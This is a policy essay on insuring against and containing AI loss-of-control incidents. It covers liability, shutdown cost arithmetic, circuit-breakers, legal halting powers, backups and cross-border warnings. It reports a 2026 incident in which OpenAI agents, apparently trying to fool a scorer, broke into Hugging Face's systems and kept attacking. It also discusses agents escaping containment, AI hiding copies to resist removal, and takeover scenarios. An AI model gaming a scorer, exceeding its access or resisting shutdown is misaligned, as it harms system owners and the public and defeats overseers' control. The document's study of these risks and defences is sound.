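Even $100 million is only a third of the insurance that OpenAI had reportedly arranged for emerging AI risks. An incident of this size doesn't need a public backstop, although victims may still need a court to decide who is liable. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

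Preventing the breach would have been cheaper. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day beforehand. It also found that the instructions and software around its public version of ChatGPT made its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. These are the company's own figures, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers expect better security alone will not be enough.

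### Wide damage under a working government

In a worse case, AI agents spread across servers in several countries and disable hospitals and payment systems before anyone can stop them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That is one executive's forecast, and President Trump has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces".

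Much of the loss might come from the response to a loss of control. Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* grades responses by how much infrastructure they interrupt. The mildest affect no more than one data centre, stronger ones shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and the strongest cut electricity and factory production, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. A government that ordered such a shutdown would cause some of the losses it then had to cover, as governments did when they closed businesses in 2020.

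A working state could absorb much of the financial loss as it did then, by replacing wages and lending to solvent firms. But it sent most of that money electronically. If officials had switched off the networks to stop the agents, the Treasury could promise to pay everyone but would have no quick way to do it. Other countries would probably be in trouble at the same time, so the international lenders that helped Ireland and Iceland would have less to spare.

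Officials would also find it hard to tell when the emergency was over. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI system from removing it. A system that resisted removal could hide copies of itself on ordinary people's devices and restart when the networks came back. In March 1933, officials could close a bank again a week after reopening it by mistake. If they restored the networks while hidden copies remained, they might have to repeat the whole shutdown.

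Money could still help with containment by changing what people do. Suppose a cloud company suspects that uncontrolled agents are running in one of its data centres. Shutting the centre for two days would cost the company $2 billion. Leaving it running carries a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that does $200 billion of damage, but the company has only $20 billion to lose. Its own average loss from waiting is

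0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion

so it is better off waiting. The average loss to everyone is $10 billion, so the public would gain if the government promised to cover the $2 billion and the company shut down at once.

The US Department of Agriculture uses a similar promise against bird flu. It pays farmers for live poultry that it orders them to destroy, but not for birds that have already died, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early loses less. An AI scheme would need a similar condition, because if it also paid the developer whose agents had escaped, it would reward the carelessness that caused the shutdown.

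### Why nobody could absorb a permanent loss

Trout, who wants the government to insure AI developers, concedes in a footnote that governments are "also judgment-proof" against existential risks. A government can pay much more than a developer can, but it too has a limit, beyond which it cannot tax, borrow or enforce a court's judgment. Trout favors public insurance partly because fees collected in advance reduce what the government must raise after a disaster, but that reason does not apply if the government does not survive.

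Every backstop that has worked relied on people the disaster had not hit. Ireland borrowed from countries with sounder finances, and taxpayers and electricity customers across Japan are still paying for Fukushima. A loss that hits every country leaves nobody outside it with money to lend or goods to sell. It also removes the state's advantage over a private insurer, because the state would no longer expect to outlast the disaster.

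A promise to pay would also fail to stop the harm from growing. A deposit guarantee can end a bank run because it removes the fear that makes depositors withdraw, but a promise to compensate victims does not remove an AI system's reason for doing damage. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to fool a scorer, and an offer from OpenAI to pay for the damage would have given them no reason to stop. A guarantee could calm investors and insurers if they panicked after an AI disaster, but it would not stop the system that caused the disaster.

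A promise to the AI system itself might work differently. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that rights to own property and make contracts could give AI systems a reason to cooperate with people. This assumes that the system wants something people can offer and believes they will deliver it. A system that could already take what it wanted would have much less reason to bargain, so such a deal could help prevent a loss of control but could hardly reverse a permanent one.

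The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody can learn from the first failure. That rules out the way states have built most of their backstops. Congress created deposit insurance after thousands of banks had failed, and terrorism reinsurance after September 11. Japan designed its compensation fund when evacuees were already waiting for payment. Even the Price-Anderson Act, which came before any large accident, has been revised over decades. A scheme for a permanent loss of control would have to work the first time, and nobody could test it beforehand on a smaller version of the same event.

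People might survive and even live comfortably under AI systems that no one could overrule. The only party rich enough to compensate them could then be the AI systems, and no court could force the systems to pay. Even if the systems did pay, people would not regain the power to decide how to live.

This seems right as an argument about compensation. It still allows for charging developers in advance, since a fee can deter a disaster that nobody could pay for afterwards. But calling the fee insurance could do harm if it led voters and officials to believe that somebody had covered the risk.

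### How much of the risk is permanent

People who favour a partial backstop can reply that most incidents will probably be smaller than a loss of control, as every AI incident so far has been. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of life with AI. But a backstop could cover nearly every incident and still leave out most of the risk.

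Suppose the United States faces the following risks over ten years. The odds are invented, and the last two rows use the health department's figure of $14.1 million for each of 342 million American lives.

| Event | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 contained incidents at $100 million each | $0.1 trillion |
| A 10 per cent chance of a $5 trillion disaster | $0.5 trillion |
| A 0.1 per cent chance of extinction | $4.8 trillion |
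| The same, if the chance is 0.01 per cent | $0.48 trillion |

If the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent, extinction accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total expected loss. At 0.01 per cent, it accounts for less than half. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so nobody can safely say that most of the expected loss would come from events a state could absorb.

The better argument for preparing is that a loss of control might start small, with agents that people can shut down at first but perhaps not a few days later, once they have spread. Gruetzemacher argues that the right preparations could allow recovery, at great cost, from some losses of control that would otherwise be permanent. On this view, the most useful thing a government can hold in reserve is the ability to act. That stretches the meaning of a backstop, but the Federal Reserve's cash in 1933 was also useful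 only because officials were ready to lend it.

### Emergency plans

An emergency plan mainly limits harm that has already begun, and governments have little planning in place for AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments rely largely on developers to detect the problem, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of many resources before anyone notices.

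China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 at least lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe an exercise that RAND has run four times in the United States, in which participants play the president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises can expose gaps, but they don't provide the authority or equipment to fill them.

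Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. Such a switch could act in time because it doesn't wait for people to decide.

The difficulty is false alarms. If an automatic switch checked each of 10,000 groups of computers once an hour and wrongly detected danger once in 10 million checks, it would make 87.6 million checks a year and raise about nine false alarms. Companies could tolerate that if each alarm paused one group of computers for an hour, but if each one cut off a region's electricity, officials would probably disconnect the switch after the first. For the most drastic measures, Gruetzemacher therefore generally wants people to decide, with very strong evidence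 and approval from the highest political level, though this may take longer than they have.

The last-resort options for stopping a rogue AI are worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways to fight an AI system that has spread around the world. A government could destroy electronics with the pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI to hunt the rogue system or crowd it out. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult and is unsure whether the crowding-out software could compete. Hunting software would probably need to be almost as unrestricted as the system it was targeting.

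A plan also needs an event to trigger it, but no single day would look like an emergency in the gradual loss of control that Gruetzemacher describes. Over years, institutions come to depend on AI and people forget how to manage without it.

### The power to halt a model

A legal power to halt a model works best as prevention. The US government can already stop a company that obeys it, as it did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under a bill Anthropic has drafted, independent evaluators would test the leading models and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

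Under the draft bill, the danger would have to pass the threshold of $1 billion of damage or 50 casualties and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would bar every other federal department and official from suspending a model's development or use, so it might leave the government with less power to halt models than it used in June. It would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill that its sponsor is now rewriting. Congress has passed neither bill.

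The July attack gives a rough idea of the speed that a halt would need.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| More than 50 agents join the new message board | a few hours |
| Hugging Face cuts access after the break-in | about two days |
| OpenAI receives the alert that leads it to stop the runs | 11 days after the new board appeared |
| OpenAI's new deadline for responders to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity | 30 minutes |
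| Evaluators' deadline to report an imminent danger under Anthropic's draft | 72 hours |

The last deadline starts only when the evaluators finish, and the department and the judge would need more time after that. The procedure could stop a company from releasing a model that had failed its tests, but it would have been too slow to stop the July attack. It might not have applied anyway, because nobody had reason to expect $1 billion of damage. The model that did most of the hacking was also an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law covering only public releases would not have applied to it.

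OpenAI's 30-minute rule is much better suited to containment, and the company says it is working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, however, and a company under pressure to finish a training run can change its own rules. A law could make such a rule compulsory and give regulators the right to test it. But neither a judge nor a developer can switch off copies of a model that someone has stolen or published.

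### Backup systems

Backups repair harm, but they have to exist beforehand. The same was true in 2020 of masks and trained nurses, which money could not supply at once. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack wiped out most of the shipping company Maersk's computer network. Maersk rebuilt it from the one surviving copy of essential records, in a Ghana office that a power cut had taken offline before the attack arrived. That copy survived by chance, but a company can plan for such an attack by keeping a copy offline. Hugging Face had another kind of backup. It could run an AI model on its own servers, so it was able to continue its investigation after the commercial tools had refused.

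Gruetzemacher would prioritise public investment in food, medicines and electricity. Stores of food could make a shutdown survivable, though they would not stop a rogue AI system. Officials who expect people to survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time. He also proposes defences that do not depend on outwitting the system, such as physical switches that let people shut down power equipment, and hardware that accepts commands only with a cryptographic key.

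Gruetzemacher suggests that strong defences might also deter an AI system, because a system that expected to fail would be less likely to try. This is the closest equivalent to a deposit guarantee, which also works best when nobody tests it. Deterrence would only work on a system that plans ahead and weighs its chances, and he acknowledges that a system facing replacement might take the risk anyway.

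RAND researchers are optimistic that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure even from an AI system far more capable than people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such safeguards would work equally well against a criminal or a hostile state using AI. But an AI system that cannot break through a safeguard may still persuade someone to let it in. Installing the safeguards could also take years, because power grids and hospitals run on old equipment that their owners replace slowly.

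### Warning other countries

The July incident showed how much time poor communication can waste. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, but they went on attacking OpenAI's own systems for another six days. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility five days later. If Hugging Face had been able to alert every large developer at once, OpenAI might have searched its records sooner. Two rival governments would find it harder to communicate than these two American companies, which had every reason to cooperate.

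A warning channel contains harm by letting others disconnect their systems before AI agents reach them, and it could also prevent a war. Gruetzemacher notes that stopping an AI system that has spread to another country would require either that country's cooperation or violating its sovereignty. A government whose hospitals were under attack from foreign data centres might bomb the data centres unless it quickly learned that their owners had lost control too.

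Chatham House suggests adapting existing institutions, because they can act without waiting for a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and a United Nations office could write procedures for incidents that cross borders. These bodies can share information and arrange calls between officials within hours, but they cannot make a country switch anything off.

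Governments agreed a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It requires a country to report an accident whose radiation could harm its neighbours. An AI treaty would have to require more, because the countries receiving the warning might have to shut down their own data centres before they had suffered any damage. They would want to know who would pay for the lost business if the warning turned out to be false, and a fund agreed in advance could cover it.
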